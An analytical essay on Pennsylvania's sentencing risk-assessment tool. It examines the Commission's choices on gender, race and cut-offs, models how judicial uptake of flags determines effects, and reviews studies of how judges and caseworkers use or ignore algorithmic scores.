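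The second half of the commissioners' argument is weaker, because removing the point for being male would help some men unless the cut-offs also moved. Suppose a man and a woman have the same age and record, worth 4 points. She scores 4, which is low risk, so the judge's form includes a recommendation for more information about her. He scores 5, which is typical risk, so his form includes no recommendation. If the Commission had removed the point and left the cut-offs alone, he would have received the same recommendation as she did, and no woman's category would have changed. However, the low-risk group would have included more men who go on to reoffend.

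The Commission didn't list this as an option. Its comparison applied the standard-deviation rule throughout, as if the rule followed from the data, but the proposal it approved the same day dropped the rule for the high-risk cut-off. The comparison also used the old cut-off of 10 points. With the adopted cut-off, removing gender would have moved women with 11 points into the high-risk category instead of women with 9, and probably fewer women have 11 points. The commissioners therefore based their decision on figures that overstated at least part of the harm to women.

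Staff had found in December 2018 that removing gender made only a marginal difference to the tool's overall accuracy. That left a question of principle about whether a court may treat two people with the same record differently because men in general reoffend more often. The students and the staff would have removed the point for gender, but the commissioners, who had the legal authority to decide, kept it.

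### Race, which produced no recommendation

None of the four recommendations concerned race, although the brief covered fairness and witnesses at the hearings consistently raised racial bias among their objections. The Commission responded in the adopted rule, stating in the Pennsylvania Code that the tool's accuracy is similar across race and that, where there is a difference, "Black offenders are favored" because the tool underestimates their risk.

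In February 2020 the statistician Alicia Carriquiry got a less reassuring result from data provided by the Commission's director, Mark Bergstrom. According to Vogt, Carriquiry calculated that the tool wrongly classed about 12% of white people and 15% of Black people as high risk. Both rates are too high for the adopted category, which holds only 4% of people, so they must be based on a lower cut-off.

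The two statements can both be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, which is also why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about COMPAS. The Commission chose the measure on which the tool favored Black defendants, and observed that moderate bias of this kind "appears to be accepted in the risk assessment field". Acceptance by people who build and study such tools is weak support for a value judgment about sentencing. The Commission's measure relies on convictions, so uneven policing affects it too.

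### What the review did not examine

Pruss criticizes the reviewers for not consulting stakeholders, meaning the people who use a tool, carry out work it creates, or are judged with its help. Pruss also criticizes them for not discussing how the tool would interact with judges' discretion. Their projections assumed that judges would act on every flag.

Others had noticed a similar gap before the Commission voted to adopt the tool. In August 2019 the AI Now Institute argued that work on the accuracy of the predictions had not shown that the tool would reduce racial disparities or the number of people in prison, and it asked the Commission to stop until it had analyzed both. On the eve of the September vote, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania’s proposed risk-assessment tool is racist, critics say* (2019) quoted Senator Street, a member of the Commission, as saying that people had expected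 the tool to reduce mass incarceration and were now discussing whether it might increase it. He could not have learned which was right from the students' error rates.

The review has a good defense. The students completed their assigned tasks in about five months, and no court had started using the tool, so they could not observe how courts used it. Pruss notes that the Commission did its own initial analysis of the tool's effects in 2021, once courts were using it. The Commission also heard from stakeholders itself, holding nineteen public hearings by September 2019. Its July notice invited testimony from associations of trial judges, public defenders, prosecutors and probation officers, and from anyone else interested.

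The review also led the Commission to abandon one scale and cut the high-risk category to about a quarter of its former size, whereas many audits have no effect. The Commission evidently found the arrangement useful. Carnegie Mellon University's *Assessment of Prior Record Score Informs Pennsylvania Commission’s Comprehensive Review* describes a second partnership with Heinz College, in 2021, on the role of criminal history in the sentencing guidelines.

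This defense works better for the students than for the Commission. Public hearings are useful for collecting objections, but witnesses mostly argue for or against a proposal, so hearings are a poor way to find out how often a judge who sees a flag would order a report. An analysis done after courts start using a tool comes too late to inform its original design.

The brief separated the tool's use from its accuracy, but the students couldn't give sound advice on accuracy without knowing something about use. A 48% error rate may be tolerable if a flag leads to a careful report, but not if it leads to a longer sentence. Judgments about the cut-off and gender also depend on what a flag leads to, since being classed as high risk harms a woman only if something bad follows from it. The Commission, which wrote the brief, already knew that judges ordered presentence reports in less than a third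 of cases. It could have asked the team to interview some judges about what they would do with a flag.

The reviewers deserve a smaller share of the blame. Their brief invited them to suggest improvements to the tool's design, so they could have asked whether a flag on a form was a good design. They also chose to project the tool's effects, which requires an assumption about how judges will behave. They could have tried several assumptions, or told the Commission that their advice about the high-risk category depended on how judges would use that category.

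Neither group was free to recommend having no tool. The legislature had ordered the Commission to adopt one, and staff told Pruss that the law required them to comply even though the mandate had never had public support. If the students had found that no version would help, the Commission could at most have asked the legislature to repeal the law.

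## Estimating what the tool will change: assumed and measured uptake

The 2019 Carnegie Mellon review also predicted what Pennsylvania's tool would do once courts had it. Judges ordered presentence investigation (PSI) reports much more often in some counties than in others, and the Commission expected the tool to reduce these differences. Pruss reproduces the reviewers' chart of county rates before and after the tool. According to its caption, if courts completed reports at the rate at which the tool flags people, "the PSI rates across counties will be more consistent".

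This projection assumes full uptake, meaning that judges act on every flag. The Commission later analyzed what had happened in the courts and found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

### A prediction that could hardly fail

The Commission uses the same scale and cut-offs everywhere, so counties with a similar mix of defendants will have similar shares of flagged cases. When the reviewers replaced each county's actual ordering rate with its flag rate, the counties were bound to look more alike. The chart therefore reflects defendants' scores and doesn't show how judges respond to them.

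The projection also holds only if some judges order fewer reports, which the tool never recommends. A judge who already orders a report in most cases can follow every flag and still order reports for typical-risk defendants.

Suppose judges order reports in 60% of cases in County A and 5% in County B, and the tool flags 22% of cases in each county, regardless of whether the judge would have ordered a report without it.

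| | County A | County B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Reports match the flags exactly | 22% | 22% | none |
| Judges follow every flag and also keep ordering their usual reports | 69% | 26% | 43 points |

Even if every judge followed every flag, most of the gap would remain.

### Counting changed sentences

An auditor who doesn't know how judges will respond can at least show how much their response matters. For Pennsylvania's tool, a simple model is enough:

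sentences changed = F × m × u × a

F is the number of flagged cases a year, and m is the share of them that would not otherwise have had a report. Uptake, u, is the share of those cases in which the judge orders a report because of the flag, and a is the share of the resulting reports that change the sentence.

In July 2019 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing estimated that the tool would flag about 9,750 cases a year. The other values in this example are invented. If 60% of flagged cases lack a report, full uptake adds 5,850 reports a year and 2% uptake adds 117. If 5% of the added reports change a sentence, about 290 sentences change each year under full uptake and about 6 under 2% uptake.

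| Uptake | Added reports | Sentences changed if 1% of reports alter one | If 5% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 117 | 1 | 6 | 23 |
| 25% | 1,463 | 15 | 73 | 293 |
| 100% | 5,850 | 59 | 293 | 1,170 |

The effect on state prisons would be smaller still. Only about 1,000 of the 9,750 flagged cases in the Commission's estimate ended in a state prison sentence. With the same invented values, full uptake would change about 30 of those sentences a year, and 2% uptake would change fewer than one.

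Each share in the model applies only to the cases left after the previous step, so an auditor can't simply insert averages from elsewhere. Because judges already order reports when they expect to learn something, the reports they order only because of a flag may change fewer sentences than their usual ones do. The model counts both harsher and lighter sentences, so a large total isn't necessarily an improvement.

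The Commission's later finding rules out anything close to full uptake, but it is consistent with either zero or 2%. If 9,750 flags represent about 22% of cases, the tool covers roughly 44,000 cases a year. Suppose judges were ordering reports in 30% of them, in line with the Commission's finding of less than a third. Full uptake would raise that rate to about 43%, an obvious increase. Uptake of 2% would raise it to only 30.3%, which could easily be hidden by normal year-to-year variation, especially since courts started using the tool in the first months of the pandemic.

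The costs depend on uptake too. Pruss reports that a presentence report can take 60 days or longer, and some defendants would spend that time in jail. If one in ten of the 5,850 additional reports kept someone in jail for an extra 60 days, each year of using the tool would add about 96 years of jail time across all defendants. Most flagged defendants are low-risk, and low-risk defendants often face only minor sentences, so for some the wait could be worse than the punishment.

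The Commission also assumed full uptake when it estimated the extra work for probation offices. It put the increase at 11% for counties that already assess people on probation and county parole, provided they did those assessments before sentencing instead of after. The figure probably counts only the 1,000 or so state prison cases as new work, on top of about 8,750 people whom county offices would assess anyway. A probation office that planned for that increase would have hired staff to write reports that judges never ordered.

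### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Researchers have measured uptake more directly in other states, mostly for pretrial decisions. Kentucky judges could already see a defendant's risk level when deciding on bail. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against setting money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, for defendants at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this sequence to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

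Albright first compared how bail decisions changed for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Subtracting one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general trend toward leniency. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for the defendants covered by the recommendation. A second comparison, of defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk, gave an increase of around 40%.

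These figures may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases, based on decisions around the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among people near the upper cut-off.

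Another check used people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A risk level could give judges almost no new information about them, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Together, these results are good evidence that advice can change judges' decisions even when it contains no new information about the defendant.

Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, had already studied the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data from more than a million criminal cases. She found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases, and both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

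The two studies are compatible. Some people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway, so a large change in bail decisions could release few additional people. Albright's data also end in 2013, which leaves less time for an effect to fade. An auditor who used Albright's percentages to predict jail numbers would probably overestimate the fall.

### Reforms that arrive together

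Some jurisdictions report much larger changes after adopting a tool. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023) collects several examples. New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell by more than 6,000 people after the state introduced the Public Safety Assessment, without an associated rise in crime or missed court dates. In Yakima County, Washington, the share of defendants released before trial rose from 53% to 73%.

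Both places made other changes at the same time. New Jersey also limited the use of money bail, which could reduce the jail population without any risk score. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a project that helps jurisdictions with pretrial reform, acknowledges that most studies can't isolate the tool's effect.

It cites one exception, a Virginia experiment in which researchers randomly chose which judges to train on a matrix that turned risk scores into recommendations. Trained judges were twice as likely to release people. The experiment tested the matrix and the training together, so a county that only prints the recommendation on a form shouldn't expect the same result.

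### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia has also used a risk tool at sentencing, which makes it a closer comparison for Pennsylvania. The tool helps judges identify people convicted of nonviolent felonies whom they could divert from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

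*Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law article, reports research in which judges overrode 57% of a tool's recommendations for diversion and 27% of its recommendations against it. This means they diverted 43% of the people the tool recommended for diversion and 27% of the people it did not. Some of that 16-point difference would probably exist without the tool, because most judges already see a defendant with a short record as a good candidate for diversion.

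The rate at which judges agree with a tool doesn't measure its influence on them. If judges divert 43 of 100 people a tool recommends for diversion, but would have diverted 40 of those 43 without the recommendation, the tool has changed only three decisions. Measuring its influence requires knowing or estimating what judges would have done without the tool.

Age explains some of the departures. In the earlier Stevenson and Doleac (2019) working paper, judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants, although young people have a high risk of reoffending. Many judges see youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. Pruss notes that young people in Virginia would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool. So a low adherence rate doesn't necessarily mean judges predict badly, since they may be pursuing a goal the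 tool doesn't account for.

The statewide average also hides large differences between judges. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020) found that judges' use of the tool was "highly variable", even though other states regarded Virginia as a model. Two defendants with the same score could therefore be treated quite differently depending on the judge.

Uptake can also be close to complete. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Albright cites research finding that the agency's release rates fell by half after it removed release recommendations from its tool. The article suggests that the officers may have had less independence than judges. Assuming full uptake would have been fairly realistic for those detention recommendations, but the Pennsylvania reviewers assumed it for judges.

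### The trial in Dane County

The most direct way to measure what a tool changes is to give it to decision-makers in some cases and withhold it in others. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the Public Safety Assessment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court commissioner and the lawyers received the scores and a recommendation in a randomly selected half of first court hearings. Random selection should have made the two groups of cases similar in other respects.

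Commissioners chose mainly between a signature bond, which lets a person leave jail without paying, and cash bail. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. The difference was clear among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime:

| Decision for people with a score of 5 | With the tool | Without the tool |
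|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no detectable effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. About 28% of people in the group with the tool were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations, though they say neither is certain. First, the scores may not have separated people well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. Second, bail itself may have made little difference. For example, they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, and that everyone else would behave the same way whichever the commissioner chose.

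If the second explanation is right, even a perfectly accurate score could achieve little. If the tool had made 13% of all decisions stricter and 5% of the people affected had responded, the rate of new crime would have fallen by about 0.65 percentage points. A trial would need nearly 150,000 cases to detect a difference that small.

The Dane County trial had a far smaller sample, probably around 4,700, so the margin of error on the difference in new crime is about 2.5 percentage points. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5. Danser and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect", which is slightly stronger than their data allow. A large benefit is very unlikely, but a small benefit or a small harm is possible.

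In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) had already found little overall impact in preliminary data. Members of the same team later asked whether the tool made decisions more accurate. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) define a mistake as either requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime if given a signature bond, or giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime. Nobody can observe the first kind directly, because the person did not get a signature bond.

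Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and 600 people in the group without the tool receive signature bonds and commit no new crime, compared with 580 in the group with it. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. The tool must therefore have led to about 20 more unnecessary bail decisions, even though nobody can identify the people affected.

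Using interim data on 1,891 first arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. Without the tool, the judge's decision differed from what the tool would have recommended in slightly more than 30% of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation increased agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at cases with the tool would have seen agreement of around 75% and might have attributed most of that agreement to the tool.

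Pennsylvania could have run a similar trial cheaply by having its courts' web application print the flag in only a random half of the eligible cases. With 9,750 such cases in a year, the Commission could have measured the effect on report ordering to within about two percentage points. That would probably be enough to detect uptake of 5%, but not 2%.

### When the algorithm replaces the judge

Much of the optimism about risk tools comes from studies that simulate their effects. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and simulated what would happen if it decided whom to release. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

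Those figures are for a court in which the algorithm makes every decision. Albright describes a four-step scale: no algorithm, predictions only, predictions with recommendations, and an algorithm that determines the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the first step with the last. Nearly all courts that use these tools are at one of the middle steps, where the benefit depends on which recommendations judges follow.

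The simulation is still useful because it estimates how much could be gained if people acted on better predictions, but that estimate is not a forecast for a tool that only gives advice. The simulation also measures success by crime and jail numbers, so a judge who is lenient with a teenager for other reasons looks like a poor predictor.

Replacing the judge with the tool doesn't always help, even in theory. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if the tool's recommendations had been final in Dane County, there would have been more unnecessary cash bail than under the judge, with no clear reduction in missed reoffenders. They preferred the judge if an unnecessary bail decision was at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed reoffender, and they did not prefer the tool under any weighting they tried. Llama 3, a large language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

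The New York and Dane County results conflict less than they seem. Kleinberg and colleagues could hold the number of people in jail constant and test whether the algorithm chose better whom to release. Dane County's tool came with rules for turning scores into recommendations, and those rules recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. The recommendations' poor results could therefore come from the rules as well as the scores.

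### How selective use changes gaps between groups

A tool could pass every fairness test and still widen a racial gap, because judges may follow its recommendations more often for one group than for another.

This can happen even if no judge treats anyone differently by race. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants. Before the tool arrives, 30% of them get lenient bail in each county, regardless of race. The tool then recommends leniency for all of them. Judges in the first county mostly ignore it, and the share who get lenient bail rises to 35%. Judges in the second county often follow it, and the share rises to 55%.

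| | Black defendants | White defendants | Lenient bail after the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First county | 800 | 200 | 35% |
| Second county | 200 | 800 | 55% |
| **Lenient bail across both counties** | **39%** | **51%** | |

Both groups are better off than before, but a gap of 12 percentage points has appeared where there was none.

Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky. An earlier version of the bail study, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), found that Black defendants benefited less from lenient recommendations than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendations. The 2025 version no longer has a separate section on this result, so the result deserves less confidence than the main finding. However, Stevenson's earlier work on Kentucky also found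 that responses varied by place in ways that could widen racial gaps.

Individual judges can also treat people with the same score differently. Pruss, summarizing Stevenson and Doleac's research, notes that Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

Discretion can also narrow a racial gap. Pruss describes a study of a Pennsylvania algorithm that screens reports of child neglect. Staff investigated Black and white children's cases at more similar rates than they would have if they had followed the algorithm's scores, because they considered each case as a whole and allowed for the algorithm's limitations.

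To find out which effect a tool has, an auditor must compare decisions for people with the same score, by group, before and after the tool is introduced. With only the later decisions, the auditor can't tell whether the tool created a gap between groups or the gap was already there.

### A juvenile tool that is valid when staff follow it

A recent Pennsylvania audit did examine what people do with the scores. When police bring in a young person accused of an offense, juvenile justice staff in many counties use the Pennsylvania Detention Risk Assessment Instrument to help decide what happens before the first court hearing. Depending on the score, the instrument recommends release, an alternative such as community supervision, or secure detention. Staff can override the recommendation and choose a more or less restrictive option.

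The Juvenile Court Judges' Commission's *Pennsylvania Detention Risk Assessment Instrument Revalidation Study* (2025) covers 14,222 screenings from 2020 to 2022. It concludes that the tool is valid "when used as designed (i.e., not overridden)". The researcher, Carrie Maloney, tested it on the 9,886 cases in which the young person was sent home or to an alternative to detention, and followed each one until the first hearing or for 60 days, whichever was shorter. Those with higher scores were more likely to miss court or face a new allegation, though 89.5% of the whole group did neither.

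Overrides were fairly uncommon. Staff overrode the tool to detain young people at a rate of 13% and released 6% of those who had scored for detention. These rates are much lower than Virginia's, but they can still change the outcome considerably. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people score for detention and the 13% applies to the other 800. Staff would release 12 of the 200 and detain 104 of the 800, so 292 would be detained, 46% more than the tool recommended.

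Overrides also affected racial fairness. The tool was about equally likely to recommend detention for young people of different races, but staff disproportionately overrode it to detain Black and multiracial youth. Black youth were up to three times as likely as white youth to be detained, regardless of their scores. A validity audit limited to the tool's recommendations would have missed these disparities.

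County rules prevented staff from following the tool in some other cases. Each county decides which offenses or circumstances require detention regardless of the score, and these rules applied to 8% of screenings. In 65% of those cases (about 740), the young person had scored for release or an alternative.

The revalidation can't establish how many overrides were mistakes, because nobody knows what the young people whom staff detained against the tool's advice would have done if released. Some overrides may reflect a danger that the score missed. Others look harder to justify, and the Juvenile Court Judges' Commission asks counties to watch particularly for overrides that cite something the score already includes, such as the seriousness of the offense, and for those made because a parent was unavailable or refused to take the child home.

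Counties can review these decisions by comparing the recommendations and outcomes that staff record. The adult sentencing tool recommends only that the judge seek more information. If there is no presentence report, reviewers can't tell from that alone whether the judge rejected the flag or never noticed it.

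## Finding out why judges follow or ignore a tool

When a Pennsylvania judge doesn't order a presentence report on a flagged defendant, an auditor needs to know why. A clearer form might help if the judge never noticed the flag, but it won't if the judge thinks the reports are useless. To tell these cases apart, someone has to ask judges how they work or watch them work. Social scientists have methods for both, and an auditor can test the results much as they would test an error rate.

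### Fifteen judges in five counties

Pruss studied judges' use of Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument after courts began receiving its flags. She approached 86 criminal court judges by email, post and phone, or through judges she had already interviewed. Fifteen (17%) agreed to talk. Five sat in Philadelphia, four in Allegheny County, and two each in Dauphin, Delaware and York counties. She also spoke to three probation officers and four current or former members of the Commission's staff.

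The interviews with judges were semi-structured, so Pruss worked from a list of topics but could follow up on whatever the judge raised. They lasted from 30 minutes to two hours, with a median of 50 minutes. Two community consultants helped shape the questions, which began with the judge's career, then covered how the judge usually chose a sentence and when the judge ordered a presentence report, and only then turned to the tool. Asking about the tool first might have led judges to give it a larger part when they described their sentencing routine.

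Pruss then coded the interviews, labeling each passage by the idea it expresses to show which ideas recur. She revised the labels as new interviews came in, looked for statements that contradicted the emerging pattern, and arrived at seven broad themes. She kept recruiting until she reached saturation, the point at which new interviews add no new information. In the two largest counties, answers about whether judges used the tool were already repeating by the third interview. She continued in smaller counties, where judges had different politics and different habits in ordering reports, and got the same answer.

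Only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the tool. Neither could recall a case in which it had affected a decision to order a report.

### What got in the way

Most of the judges' reasons had little to do with the accuracy of the predictions. The judges had already decided when to order a presentence report, and none of them was looking to change. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in more serious cases, and some almost never.

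Nearly half of the judges didn't find the reports helpful. In many counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, a report contains information a judge can get by talking to the defendant. Judges said reports influenced their sentences only in unusual situations, such as when a criminal record was very old. This was true even where the reports included a detailed assessment of risk and needs. If these judges are typical, the tool would have changed few sentences even if every judge had followed every flag.

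Many judges also couldn't find the flag or didn't know what it meant. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the guideline form, which one judge called "the world's least user-friendly form". Another didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Thirteen of the 15 judges had some misconception about the tool, such as thinking that it showed them risk scores, that it covered drunk-driving cases, or that they had to do something to generate the result.

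The Commission had promised six months of training and orientation from January 2020, and its staff told Pruss that the pandemic derailed their information campaign. The pandemic is probably only part of the explanation. One judge had an online judicial education session running in the background while Pruss interviewed them. A chief probation officer said that many judges didn't really understand the risk assessments already in their presentence reports, which were unrelated to the new tool.

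Over half the judges wanted different information. Some wanted to know how different sentences affect reoffending, which a prediction of reconviction doesn't show. Others wanted a fuller assessment of the defendant's needs, the calculation behind the score, or the words "high", "moderate" or "low". One judge wanted information only about low-risk defendants and another only about high-risk ones, so no single form would have satisfied everyone. Removing the risk category from the form had made the tool less objectionable to critics but less useful to judges.

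Fixing only one of these problems would probably achieve little. If the Commission redesigned the form so that every judge saw the flag, judges who already order a report after every trial would do nothing differently, and judges who consider the reports useless would still not order them.

### The part played by distrust

Researchers often explain judges' resistance to a tool as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms that comes from a lack of confidence in them. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin offer another explanation, that professionals resist tools that could replace their skills or help managers monitor them. Pruss found some evidence of both. One judge said voters had elected "a judge, not a robot", and about half worried that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity. Others mentioned racial bias or thought experienced judges did better without help.

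But she considers distrust secondary. Judges usually raised it later in the interview, once she began asking about their concerns. A narrow majority supported using risk assessment at some stage of a case, and most said they followed the sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion. Four judges were outspoken supporters of other risk tools, but only one of them regularly consulted this tool. One supporter preferred the assessment that local probation officers already included in presentence reports, calling it "shinier and faster".

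The order in which people mention their reasons is weak evidence, because a judge may find it easier to call a tool unhelpful than to admit distrusting it. The four supporters are better evidence, because they show that judges can ignore a tool without distrusting algorithms, though distrust may still have been enough to put off some of the others. Pruss describes the judges' behavior as resistance, but that word doesn't fit a judge who had never noticed the flag.

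### Side effects that people feared

Some of the people Pruss interviewed thought the tool would do harm if judges followed it. One probation officer had feared "a flood of cases" and was thankful it never came, because the department couldn't have handled it. A second called the tool "another unfunded mandate" and expected wider use to slow already backlogged sentencing while defendants waited in jail. A judge refused to keep someone in jail eight more weeks just because a computer program had recommended a report.

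Another judge worried that the flag's wording, "Additional Information", might suggest that the defendant is dangerous, because everyone knows the flag comes from a risk tool. Roughly four in five flags should concern low-risk defendants, so a judge who drew that conclusion would usually be wrong.

Pruss couldn't observe any of these effects, because hardly anyone followed the flags. But the fears help explain the judges' behavior. A judge who ignores a flag to spare a low-risk defendant two months in jail may be making a sensible decision, so an auditor shouldn't assume it would be better if judges followed the tool more often.

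### How far the interviews can be trusted

Fifteen judges is a small sample. Even if Pruss had picked them at random, two regular users out of 15 would be compatible with regular use by anywhere from about 2% to 40% of judges statewide. But the judges chose whether to take part. Pruss thinks this made the sample more familiar with the tool than average, and some judges did decline because they said they knew too little about it. If she is right, use statewide is even lower than in her sample. Judges with complaints may also have been keener to talk than judges who quietly followed the flags, which would make the sample understate use.

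Pruss discloses that she regularly contributes to campaigns against technology of this kind and has attended rallies held by the community group that helped with the study. She ends her paper by arguing that risk assessment tools should be abolished. These commitments could have affected which questions she asked and which answers she emphasized, and she coded the interviews herself. However, her published interview guide is fairly balanced, with questions about a case where the tool changed a sentence and one where it had no effect. She also quotes judges who defend risk tools in the paper.

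The best check is the Commission's own finding of no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports, since the Commission had no obvious reason to want its tool to fail. If most of the judges who turned Pruss down had been following the flags, the rate should have changed. Both sources therefore indicate that judges made little use of the tool, but the interviews are the only evidence of why. Nobody has tested whether a better form or better training would lead Pennsylvania judges to order more reports.

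Pennsylvania's tool is also unusual because it shows judges neither a score nor a recommended sentence. Auditors of other tools can't assume that judges will ignore those too, but they can look for the same causes. Pruss's case for abolition relies heavily on studies from other states, where effects were small or faded. Her own interviews add little to that case because almost nobody used Pennsylvania's tool, which makes them poor evidence of what happens when judges do use one.

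### Judges who do use the scores

Virginia's tool, unlike Pennsylvania's, recommends a type of sentence. For *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan anonymously surveyed all 161 of the state's circuit court judges, with a supporting letter from the chief justice. Of the 85 who replied (53%), about half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and about a third said they usually did.

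A judge can consider a tool's result without following it. *Assessing Risk* (2019), Garrett and Monahan's summary of their research, reports that the share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative sentence in the 2016 fiscal year ranged from 7% to 85%, depending on the judge.

Many judges blamed a shortage of programs. Seven in ten rated local options such as outpatient drug treatment "less than adequate", and three-quarters said that having more options would change their sentencing. The researchers tested this explanation against state data on treatment services. The likelihood of an alternative sentence without jail rose from 44% in the areas with the fewest treatment resources to 71% in those with the most. This supports the judges' explanation but doesn't prove that new programs would lead to more diversion, since areas with more resources may differ in other ways, such as the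 kinds of cases they have.

Judges' accounts of their own knowledge need checking too. Eight in ten said they were familiar or very familiar with the tool. But when Metz, Monahan and colleagues interviewed some of the state's judges at length for *Risk and Resources* (2019), a number of them knew nothing about the tool's function or empirical basis. Two of the 26 slides in the training for new judges covered the tool.

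An agency might try to increase use of a tool by requiring judges to give written reasons for their decisions. Six in ten Virginia judges thought that more low-risk offenders would get alternatives if judges had to explain in writing why they refused one, but two-thirds opposed such a rule. Judges can also comply without explaining much. When Kentucky required written reasons from judges who set cash bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger".

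Time pressure can make a score more attractive to judges. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large courts, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and the judges had little to read beforehand except the police account of the arrest. Many valued the scores for this reason, even when they doubted the scores' accuracy. One judge found very high and very low scores the most useful.

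The judges also cited scores that supported their decisions and set aside those that did not. One said he sometimes cited a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Another told Esthappan that the scores overlooked high-capacity gun magazines. Months later, Esthappan watched that judge detain a low-risk defendant because he had carried one. An auditor who counted how often judges mention a score in court would overestimate its influence, because some judges mention it to defend a decision they would have made anyway.

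### Caseworkers who saw the score last

Interviews depend on memory and candor, so it helps to record people while they decide. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate 207 reports of child abuse or neglect. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home within two years. Those teams looked at the score after their initial discussion and before the final decision.

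When a very high or very low score agreed with the caseworkers' view, they took it as confirmation and moved on. They found scores in the middle useless, and one described a 12 as "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted removal rate for each score, which would have given the 12 a definite meaning, but they discussed only the score.

When a score contradicted caseworkers' own assessment, they usually explained it away. They said the tool relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. Some of these criticisms were correct, since the tool didn't use any information from the current report. But caseworkers also wrongly expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool didn't use criminal records and everyone had attended a three-hour training session. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team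 question a score that agreed with the team's assessment.

A high score changed the final decision in only two cases. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but that test is weak because its margin of error is wide. The odds of an investigation could still be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The transcripts are more convincing, because they show teams being surprised by a score and keeping their decision anyway.

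As in Pennsylvania, the researchers found little sign that opposition to algorithms was the main cause. The order of events may have contributed, since people who have just reached a view together have a reason to defend it. No team saw the score first, so the study can't show how much the order mattered. It also covers only one county, soon after the tool arrived, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

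Staff elsewhere have responded more to risk scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Northampton County in which giving supervisors a score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk.

### Lawyers who wanted a tool and left it unused

In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentencing.

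Interviews suggested that established work routines and doubts about the benefits discouraged use of the software. Some lawyers distrusted it because it lacked facts they knew about a case, even though its predictions were better than their intuition. Ethical questions about its design also reduced their trust. Distrust seems to have mattered more among these lawyers than among the Pennsylvania judges, so Pruss's ranking of causes may not hold for other tools or professions.

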